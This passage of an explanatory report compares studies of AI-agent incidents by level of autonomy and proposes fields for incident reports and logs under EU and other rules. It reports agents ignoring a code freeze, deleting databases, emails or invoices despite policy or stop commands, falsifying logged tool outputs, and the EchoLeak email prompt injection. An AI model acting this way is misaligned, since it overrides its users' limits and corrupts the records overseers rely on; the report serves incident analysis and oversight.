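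| Autonomy shown | Harmful, all records | Harmful, field events | Harmful, researchers' findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 7 of 83 | 6 of 7 | 1 of 76 |
| Approval-gated | 2 of 25 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 23 |
| Semi-autonomous | 40 of 169 | 40 of 52 | 0 of 117 |
| Fully autonomous | 32 of 59 | 30 of 33 | 2 of 26 |

At every level of autonomy, most field events were harmful, but hardly any of the researchers' findings were. Assistants have a low share of harmful records mainly because researchers supplied 92% of their records, compared with 44% for fully autonomous agents. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records, none of them harmful. Excluding it raises the overall share of harmful records from 24% to 31%.

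Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the shares for the full catalogue would be if every autonomy level had the same mix of disclosure routes. The shares would be 42% for assistants, 41% for approval-gated copilots, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous agents, so the steep rise disappears.

The adjusted figures are not evidence that autonomy makes no difference. Failures often become public because they hurt somebody, so if autonomy causes more harm, it will also produce more field events, and holding the mix of events constant will hide some of the effect. Kumar and colleagues say that comparing events within a disclosure route isn't a causal adjustment. The figure for approval-gated copilots is also very fragile, because it depends on one or two field records in each category.

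The results also depend on which records are included. The main analysis leaves out 36 records in which a person acted on an AI system's output, and 31 of those involved harm. Leaving them out is reasonable in a study of what agents do, but it removes many harms from the low end of the spectrum, where the AI only advises. If all 36 counted as assistants, the assistants' share would be 32% instead of 8%.

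An even bigger problem is that nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, so the registry can't show which type of agent is more harmful per run. The table has 32 harmful records for fully autonomous agents and 2 for approval-gated ones. Suppose harm was equally likely to become public for both types. If people used both equally often, fully autonomous agents would be 16 times as harmful per run. If people used fully autonomous agents 32 times as often, those agents would be half as harmful per run.

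Incident collections are especially likely to miss cases where an approval step prevented harm. If an engineer refuses a command that would have deleted a database, there is usually nothing to report and nobody outside the company to report it. Even when harm does occur, companies rarely mention it in their financial filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents of all kinds with the filings of the companies involved to the US securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents there. Companies can disclose incidents elsewhere, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but incident databases still depend largely on journalists and other outsiders.

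Kumar and colleagues work for a company that sells security products for agents. They disclose this as a conflict of interest that could affect which events they collected and how they coded them. The company might benefit if agents looked dangerous, but the researchers argue against the most alarming interpretation of their figures. The conflict is therefore a better reason to check their selection of events than to doubt their warning against that interpretation.

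### Twelve failures at low and high autonomy

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, by Canwen Wang, Qing Xiao, Haiyi Zhu and Hong Shen, examines how failures differ with autonomy rather than how often they cause harm. The researchers started with 3,754 records from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They selected records that named any of 98 agent products, that the databases had tagged as "agentic", or that had "agent" or "bot" in the title. This gave 979 records, or 950 without duplicates.

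They then excluded 135 cases that didn't involve an agent, 52 without an actual failure or harm, and 68 in which the problem didn't arise between an agent and the people using or encountering it. That left 695 incidents. To estimate how many incidents the search had missed, they screened a random sample of 280 records it hadn't found, and 23 qualified. At that rate, the search missed roughly 230 incidents in total, though all 23 fitted the categories the team already had.

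Wang and colleagues coded autonomy from the role people actually held when the failure occurred. In the low band, a person takes part in each contribution the agent makes. In the high band, the agent leads, and people only delegate the task, approve its proposals or observe the results. Two of the researchers independently coded 139 incidents and agreed almost completely, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The team placed 453 incidents in the low band and 242 (35%) in the high band.

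They also sorted the incidents into 12 types of failure, all of which occurred in both bands. One incident could belong to several types.

| Failure | Low | High | Example at low autonomy | Example at high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | 63 | 25 | Chatbots claim to be licensed therapists | Reddit users take a bot's comments for a person's |
| Unclear source of information | 184 | 40 | A chatbot invents newspaper articles | A coding assistant allegedly copies code without attribution |
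| Limited visibility | 19 | 19 | A smart speaker sends someone a private conversation | An agent tidying a desktop deletes 15 years of family photos |
| Insufficient control | 45 | 36 | A chatbot won't return to the user's topic | An agent ignores a code freeze |
| Doing more than the user asked | 170 | 91 | An image tool lightens a student's skin in a "professional" headshot | An agent asked to find cheap eggs buys them |
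| Undetected failure | 114 | 38 | A consultancy's report contains invented references | An agent's faulty access check ships in over 170 apps |
| No timely intervention | 6 | 54 | A phone announces the winner of a darts final before it starts | An agent deletes a database and its backups in about nine seconds |
| Failed intervention or handover | 25 | 17 | A companion chatbot continues sexual advances after users reject them | An agent deletes emails despite stop commands |
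| No effective repair | 22 | 20 | A false accusation returns three days after its removal | An agent wipes part of a hard drive, and recovery largely fails |
| Drift over time | 43 | 13 | A chatbot learns abusive language from its users | A vending-machine agent gives away stock until the business fails |
| Overextended authority | 16 | 28 | An assistant still shows code that its owners have made private | An agent inherits an engineer's elevated access |
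| Emotional or cognitive dependency | 49 | 5 | A teenager becomes intensely attached to a companion chatbot | A driver stops supervising a car that usually drives itself well |

At low autonomy, the failure is most often something the agent says or shows. At high autonomy, it is more often something the agent has already done, which can be harder to correct. A company can retract a false report, but it can't restore a deleted file without a copy. The harm can also reach people who never used the agent. In one case, an agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list and couldn't restore their place.

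High-autonomy incidents make up 35% of the whole collection, but their share differs most clearly between two of the rarer failures. They account for 54 of the 60 cases in which people saw a failure but had no chance to stop it in time, and only 5 of the 54 cases of emotional or cognitive dependency.

Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. A person who takes part in an agent's every contribution usually has a chance to intervene, so cases with no such chance will tend to fall in the high band. Wang and colleagues point out that emotional dependency needs only repeated conversation. They don't use the counts to estimate how common each failure is in real use.

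High-autonomy incidents account for 35% of the cases in which an agent did more than the user asked, the same as their share of the whole collection. Going beyond the request was therefore no more common in high-autonomy incidents than in the others in this collection, although the cases differ in kind and include both buying eggs and altering a photograph.

All 12 categories of failure occur in both bands, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Wang and colleagues built the categories from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents, and they acknowledge that a different mix might have produced different categories. Broad categories are also more likely to appear in both bands. For example, "no effective repair" covers both a false statement that keeps coming back and a wiped hard drive.

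Some of the differences between the bands may also come from permissions rather than autonomy, because many of the low-autonomy examples involve chatbots with few tools, while many of the high-autonomy ones involve agents that can change files or spend money. The incidents run from 2016 to 2026, and most of the high-autonomy ones are recent. Wang and colleagues accept that they are partly comparing older systems with newer ones.

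### The same incident under different coding rules

The two studies can classify the same event differently. Suppose the hotel group's agent plans and tests a repair by itself, an engineer approves the release, and the new version charges guests twice. Under the registry's rules, this is probably an approval-gated incident, the second-lowest of four levels. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, it is a high-autonomy incident, because the engineer only approved what the agent proposed. They would put it in the same band if the engineer had seen nothing until after the release. They note this as a limitation, since only an engineer who saw the request beforehand could have prevented the release.

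A reader therefore can't combine the registry's figures for "approval-gated" agents with the second study's figures for "low autonomy". The studies also differ in which events they include. EchoLeak is in the registry, but the second study would exclude it because it harmed nobody.

Both studies code something much closer to effective than to intended autonomy. That is sensible for explaining incidents, but it makes a policy of *requiring* approval look safer than it is. If an agent acts without the approval it was supposed to get, the incident moves into a more autonomous category. Replit's agent, for example, ignored a freeze and counts as semi-autonomous. The approval-gated category therefore leaves out cases in which the agent should have asked but didn't.

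*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) applied another coding rule to 1,400 records from the AI Incident Database. Two language models coded the records, a fixed procedure settled their disagreements, and the paper kept the 1,213 incidents in which AI was central to the harm. A system counted as "agentic" if it pursued an objective over several steps and acted on the world with limited supervision, so the category includes self-driving cars and patrolling robots. Of the agentic systems, 32% were stopped, compared with 23% of those that assisted a human decision and 18% of the rest.

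This is compatible with the finding that people rarely have time to intervene at high autonomy, because the two studies measure different things. In Perez's data, institutions made 87% of the stops, for example when a company withdrew a product or a regulator suspended a permit. A regulator can take a robotaxi off the road even if no passenger could have braked in time.

Perez's results on missing stops fit the other study better. In some incidents, a stop was possible in principle but nobody had the means to make it. Technology was the missing element in 30 of 35 such agentic cases, while legal or institutional authority was missing in 87% of such non-agentic cases. However, Perez warns that autonomy was one of the less reliable labels, and that stops which prevented harm unnoticed are less likely to reach the database.

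### What data would show an effect?

To estimate how autonomy affects harm, researchers would need to know how many runs took place at each level of autonomy, including those in which nothing went wrong. They would also need to look for harm equally carefully at every level. If nobody watches an agent, its mistakes may go unnoticed, and it could look safer than a supervised agent whose mistakes are recorded.

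The runs would also have to be comparable. People might give agents more freedom on tasks that seem safe, which would make autonomy look harmless, or on long and difficult tasks, which would make it look dangerous. The model, the tools and the user's experience could also differ. Wang and colleagues suggest testing the same model on the same task with different arrangements for human involvement. Yan's experiment was a small test of roughly this kind, but the agent's day was simulated, so nobody could actually be harmed.

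Detecting differences in rare harms requires far more data. Suppose one run in 10,000 causes serious harm when a person must approve each action, and two in 10,000 do when the agent acts alone. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 235,000 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Only a company with a widely used agent could easily collect that many. It could randomly assign different approval settings to similar users, starting with tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, and compare the results.

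Such a trial would have to record both the setting each user received and the supervision that took place. Comparing the assigned settings would show the effect of intended autonomy, meaning what happens when a company requires approval, including approvals that people click without reading. Random assignment makes this comparison fair. The effect of effective autonomy is harder to isolate because nobody can randomly assign a person to pay attention. Users who read every request may also choose safer tasks or write clearer instructions, so their runs might go better even if their reviews never caught a mistake.

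## What should an incident report say about autonomy, and what do the rules require?

Incidents can be compared by autonomy only if someone records it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* had to infer autonomy from news reports because neither of the databases it used has a field for it. They also lack fields for four related facts: how many actions the agent took between the last human input and the harm, whether there was a checkpoint such as an approval step, whether anyone could undo the result, and who bore the harm.

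### What researchers want reports to contain

Pustozerova and colleagues list 17 items for reports on security incidents. Six of these form three pairs that separate what the design allowed from what happened: possible and actual autonomy, available tools and tools used, and planned sub-agents and those that ran. They also want reports to include the chain of delegation back to the person or agent that started the task, and the identity under which the agent acted.

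*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, starts from three kinds of possible causes and then identifies the information needed to test them. System factors are the fixed parts of an agent, such as its training and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the task, tools and information in a particular run. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting.

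All three could have contributed when the booking agent deleted the invoices. Its software failed to block the command (a system factor), its database password gave it more access than the task needed (a contextual factor), and it took the instruction "put things right with the guests" to include deleting their invoices (a cognitive error).

To test such explanations, an investigator needs activity logs, system documentation and information about tools. Some of this is too sensitive for a report, so Ezell and colleagues separate the information a report should contain from the information companies should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

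| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts, such as tool outputs that reveal nothing about the user | All inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, with times |
| System documentation | The exact version, links to public documents, and settings that aren't sensitive | Technical documents and a history of changes |
| Tools | Each tool's name, version and functions, and whether it needs credentials | What the agent tried to do with each tool, how it got access, and the tool's state before and after |

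They use EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show why the third column matters. Public advisories describe what happened, but leave open whether Copilot mistook the attacker's hidden instructions for the user's or recognised that they weren't the user's and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning.

This scheme has no separate field for autonomy. Ezell and colleagues cite a classification of aviation accidents that includes unsafe supervision, but their own list of causes doesn't. A missing approval step could count as a software fault, but an engineer who approves requests unread doesn't fit any of the listed causes. They say the list isn't exhaustive, so this is easy to fix.

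The table compares the three proposals on the fields that matter most for autonomy.

| Field | Pustozerova and colleagues | Ezell and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended autonomy | Yes | No, though system documents may show it | No |
| Effective autonomy | Yes | No, though logs may show it | Yes, as the level at which the agent ran |
| Actions since the last human input | No, though message histories may show it | No, though logs may show it | Yes |
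| Approval steps | Only as part of autonomy | Only as part of the software's logs | Yes |
| Available tools | Yes | Yes | No |
| Tools used | Yes, with the exact calls | Kept for investigators | No |
| Identity and delegation | Yes | Partly: how the agent got access | No |
| Reversibility | No | Partly: the tool's state before and after | Yes |
| Who bore the harm | No | No | Yes |

The proposals differ partly because they are for different people. Wang and colleagues describe gaps in public databases, whose editors usually know only what journalists have found out. Short factual fields suit these editors, who can't be expected to obtain an agent's full message history. Ezell and colleagues write for developers and deployers, who have the logs. Pustozerova and colleagues focus on attacks, so they ask for details such as login tokens and changes to the agent's memory, but leave out who was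 harmed.

An incident report could combine the three without becoming very long. It could describe the harm, the intended limits and how they were enforced once, then describe each consequential action in one line. The company would keep the full log.

### A model record for the booking website

The record below applies this format to the invented run in which the booking agent deleted three invoices. It adds a few details, including the engineer's own account.

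| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | At 14:43, the agent permanently deleted three incorrect invoices |
| Who bore the harm | The hotel group, which may need the invoices for its accounts |
| Agent | Coding agent, with the exact versions of its model and software |
| Task | Fix the fault that overcharged guests and put things right with them |
| Intended limit | Under the hotel group's written policy, the agent may recommend deletions but not make them |
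| Enforcement of the limit | None: the agent's database password allowed deletion, and no rule made it ask first |
| Changes to settings during the run | None |
| Last human input before the harm | The engineer approved an email at 14:42, one second after the request, and the agent sent it |
| Attempt to stop the agent | The engineer pressed stop at 14:43:20, and the agent halted four seconds later, after the deletion |
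| Engineer's account | "I read the first request of each kind and skimmed the rest" |

| Time | Consequential action | Account used | Intended autonomy | Approval step and response | Effective autonomy | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:20 | Releases the fix | Engineer's | Low | Yes, approved after 3 minutes | Probably low | Yes |
| 14:26 | Opens guests' booking records | Agent's | Low | Yes, approved after 45 seconds | Probably low | No |
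| 14:35 | Refunds guest A | Agent's | Low | Yes, approved after 30 seconds | Probably low | Not easily |
| 14:36–14:37 | Refunds guests B and C | Agent's | Low | Yes, approved after 2 seconds and 1 second | Probably high | Not easily |
| 14:40 | Emails guest A | Agent's | Low | Yes, approved after 40 seconds | Probably low | No |
| 14:41–14:42 | Emails guests B and C | Agent's | Low | Yes, approved after 2 seconds and 1 second | Unclear (same text as the first email) | No |
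| 14:43 | Deletes three invoices | Agent's | None | No approval step | High | No |

The record shows two separate problems. For the invoices, the settings didn't match the hotel group's intention, because the software allowed deletion even though the policy forbade it. For the refunds to guests B and C, the settings were right, but the engineer had the chance to review the refunds and probably didn't. A password with narrower permissions would fix only the first problem. Clearer refund requests might help with the second, although no refund went wrong in this run.

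It also separates what the log shows from what the investigator infers. The approval times come from the log, while "probably high" is a judgement that another investigator could dispute. A form that allowed only "high" or "low" would hide the doubt about the emails.

Pustozerova and colleagues leave to future research how to document autonomy and which items should be mandatory. The record above is one possible answer, and nobody has tested it. A simple test would be to have several investigators independently fill in the last two columns from the same log. If they often disagreed about effective autonomy, it would be better to leave out the rating and report only the settings and approval times.

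Even a field such as "approved after 45 seconds" can be hard to fill in. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a web agent's log may record only that the user clicked on a certain part of the page, and somebody then has to establish that this was the "approve" button. People's recollections may also conflict with the log or with one another, which is a reason to include the engineer's account but label it as such.

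### What current rules ask for

Most of the existing rules deal with intended autonomy or with neither kind.

| Rule | What it requires or asks for | Kind of autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Systems that record events automatically | Neither, though the records may be evidence of effective autonomy |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets people oversee and stop the system | Intended |
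| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | Neither, though the logs may be evidence of effective autonomy |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers assign suitable people to oversight and keep logs | Effective in part, but with no duty to report it |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers report serious incidents | Neither |
| Code of Practice for general-purpose models, Commitment 9 | Developers of the most capable models report serious incidents and their causes | Neither by name, though an account of causes may cover both |
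| OECD reporting framework | The system's maximum autonomy level, as an optional answer | Closest to intended |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Limits on autonomy and checkpoints for human approval | Mainly intended |

The AI Act articles in this table apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems used in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and some systems built into regulated products. A coding agent that repairs a hotel's website probably isn't high-risk, so these articles wouldn't cover most of the incidents described earlier, even if they had happened in the EU after the articles took effect.

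The starting dates for Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 changed in July 2026. They are now 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), and Pustozerova and colleagues give that date for Article 73.

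The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* also postpones most of the section that determines which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much Article 73 can require before December 2027. A provider that reports an incident before then may lack the logs that Articles 12 and 19 will later require.

Article 14 comes closest to addressing autonomy. It requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", according to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). People must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, and to stay aware of automation bias. These duties mostly concern how a provider designs and supplies a system. A provider could meet them with a clear approval screen and a working stop button even if the deployer's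 staff approved everything without reading it.

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This would help in the earlier example of a junior employee who can't realistically refuse. But deployers don't have to record how well those people supervised the system.

The logging duties are similarly general. Pustozerova and colleagues note that Articles 12, 19 and 26 don't prescribe fields for tool calls, delegation or changes to an agent's memory. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also be too short for an attack that somebody plants gradually. But authorities can obtain a provider's logs with a reasoned request under Article 21, so they would benefit if companies chose to keep detailed ones.

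Some of these duties may become narrower for AI built into products. The amending law the European Union adopted in July 2026 allows limits on several articles, including 12, 14 and 19, where product-safety law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this covers.

The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that Article 73 requires providers to promptly notify national authorities of serious incidents. The duty depends on harm, so a compromised system alone doesn't trigger it. Without evidence of serious harm, EchoLeak would fall outside the duty even if Copilot counted as high-risk. The rule also makes the provider responsible for reporting, although the deployer is more likely to know whether anybody was supervising the agent.

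The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns and accountability among the aims of this duty. Both are good reasons to ask about effective autonomy. If twenty companies reported incidents in which a person had approved the harmful action within two seconds, an authority could see that the approval step was failing across companies. Without the approval times, the same reports might look like twenty unrelated human errors.

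Under the Code of Practice, developers of the most capable general-purpose models follow a separate route and report incidents to the EU's AI Office. The code's third draft, quoted by Ezell and colleagues, called for the "chain of events" behind an incident and a "root cause analysis". To answer well, a developer would have to explain what people approved or could have stopped, but it could also write about the model's outputs and barely mention supervision. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the final code's commitment the EU's most detailed instrument on incident reporting in practice. They note that it acknowledges companies can't reconstruct all the necessary information afterwards.

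The OECD does ask about autonomy directly. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out 29 criteria, of which seven are mandatory. Criterion 26, which is optional, is the "maximum autonomy level of AI system(s)" and uses the four levels described earlier, from no-action to high-action autonomy.

For the booking agent, the answer would be "high", because the agent can edit a test copy without asking. The answer would be the same if the agent had asked before deleting the invoices, so it doesn't help explain the incident. The main problem is the word "maximum". The question would be much more useful if it were changed to "autonomy level at the time of the harmful action", with the same four answers.

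Under another, slightly more helpful criterion, reporters must state how the AI system relates to the incident. Their options include direct cause, human error, and a single category for overreliance and intentional misuse. "Overreliance" could describe the quick refund approvals, but it shares a category with intentional misuse, which is almost the opposite problem.

It makes sense to keep the autonomy question optional in a form that anyone can submit, because a guest who notices a wrong refund wouldn't know the agent's settings. But Perset and colleagues let other reporting schemes make more criteria mandatory, so a regulator could require an answer only from developers and deployers. The European Commission says it wants its own reporting to align with the OECD's framework, but it would do better to improve the autonomy question than to copy it.

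Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework is voluntary guidance rather than a reporting rule. It advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deployment, and to define when a person must approve its actions. A deployer that followed this advice would already have written down the agent's intended autonomy, and an investigator could copy it into the report.

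### A precedent from crash reporting

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration already collects data on something close to effective autonomy for cars. Its Standing General Order 2021-01 requires carmakers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or a level 2 driver-assistance feature was active at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

Under the amendment that took effect in June 2025, companies have five days to report more serious crashes, such as those that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, or inflated an airbag. For automated driving systems, they must also report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

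The order depends on what was active in a particular car at a particular time, not just on what the manufacturer designed the car to do. That makes it a better model for incident reports than the OECD's "maximum". The 30-second window also covers crashes in which a feature switches itself off just before impact. Otherwise a company could truthfully say that the human was driving at the moment of the crash, even if they had only a second to react.

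An agent could hand over control in the same unhelpful way. For example, the booking agent might cause a fault, fail to repair it, and ask the engineer to take over one minute before guests start to complain. A report that covered only that last minute would describe the website as under human control.

However, a fixed window wouldn't work as well for agents. A car crash usually follows quickly from its cause, while an agent's faulty code may sit on a website for weeks before it charges a customer twice. Pustozerova and colleagues say it is still unclear how much activity before and after an incident companies need to log. A sensible starting point would be to include the action that caused the harm, however long ago it happened, and everything before it back to the last time a person gave an instruction or assessed the agent's work.

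The order also leaves unsolved the harder problem of determining how much attention the human was paying. Knowing that a feature was active doesn't show whether the driver was watching the road or asleep. For agents, the equivalent of asking whether a feature was active would be asking which approval rules applied. A regulator could start with that question, because companies can answer it from their records, and add questions about human attention once there is a reliable way to answer them.

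### Cost, privacy, secrecy and altered logs

The most obvious objection to detailed logs is their size. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to save an agent's reasoning, its messages and as much as possible of the text it worked from, which adds up quickly for an agent that runs all night. They concede that reducing this volume is an unsolved problem, and that too much paperwork could itself cause failures.

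Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping complete logs for a default period and extending it when somebody reports an incident. Companies could also keep logs longer for risky uses, such as agents that can make purchases. This seems reasonable, but the default period needs to be long enough for someone to notice an incident. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years after detecting a policy violation. The first of Anthropic's own misconfigured tests went unnoticed for about three months, so a 30-day limit on those logs would have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked for it.

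The fields about autonomy account for little of the storage cost. An approval takes only a few words and two timestamps to record, while the text an agent reads during one task can be as long as a book. A company that can't afford to keep everything could delete that text first and keep the settings, approvals and tool calls for longer. An investigator might then be unable to explain why the agent deleted the invoices, but could still establish that nobody had approved the deletion.

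Privacy is a more serious objection, because an agent's log may contain guests' bookings, private emails and passwords. European data-protection law requires companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Under zero-retention agreements, an AI company stores nothing by default, which may make a full investigation impossible. Ezell and colleagues think companies could limit these agreements to carefully chosen customers.

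Companies can avoid much of the conflict by keeping the log separate from the report. The hotel group needs to know which guest got which refund, but a public report can refer to "guest B". Pustozerova and colleagues recommend fixed categories instead of free text for standardised reports, because a written description can easily reveal who was involved. Each category has to be broad enough to cover several incidents, or a rare combination of categories could identify a company or person.

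In reports on autonomy, the category "approval given" protects people's identities, but it covers both a careful review and a one-second click. Splitting it by approval time, for example into under five seconds, five to sixty seconds, and longer, would preserve most of what matters without identifying anybody.

Companies may also object that logs reveal trade secrets, such as the instructions and software that make their agent better than a rival's. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attack in which someone deliberately causes an incident, hoping that the mandatory report will expose confidential information. They propose releasing different amounts of detail to the public, to people who need to reproduce the incident, and to courts. The AI Act similarly requires authorities that obtain logs to keep them confidential. For severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators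 examine the system on the company's premises.

But if only a regulator sees the evidence, outsiders can't tell whether the regulator investigated properly, and Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the expertise to do so. They suggest publishing part of the data or regular summaries of trends. Settings and approval times are good candidates for publication because they reveal little about how an agent works. Amazon could have stated whether anybody approved the deletion Kiro carried out without disclosing anything useful to a competitor.

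Some of the reluctance to report comes from fear of blame. An engineer who expects to lose their job won't volunteer that they approved forty refunds without reading them. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove names from reports, and protect people who report from punishment. They take this as evidence that reporting can be mandatory while those who report are treated leniently. A similar arrangement would be especially useful for reporting effective autonomy, because the person who approved a request is often the only one who knows whether they read it.

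The last objection is that agents or attackers may alter the logs. OpenAI's agents, for example, falsified some recorded tool outputs. An attacker who knows which fields a report must contain could also design an attack that leaves no trace in them.

Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store logs in a form that resists tampering or at least reveals it. One common method gives each entry a code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code, so if someone changes an old entry, the codes no longer match. This method doesn't check whether an entry was true when it was written, so if an agent falsely writes "the engineer approved this" in its own notes, the log will preserve the false statement.

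It therefore matters which program writes the entry. The software that displays the approval request should record the answer itself, in a place the agent can't write to. For the booking website, the refund tool could keep its own record of each payment and its approval, and the database could do the same for deletions. To hide an unapproved deletion, an agent would then have to alter two independent records consistently. Even so, Pustozerova and colleagues regard the completeness and reliability of reports as an open problem. An investigator should state which entries come from a system that the agent could have changed.
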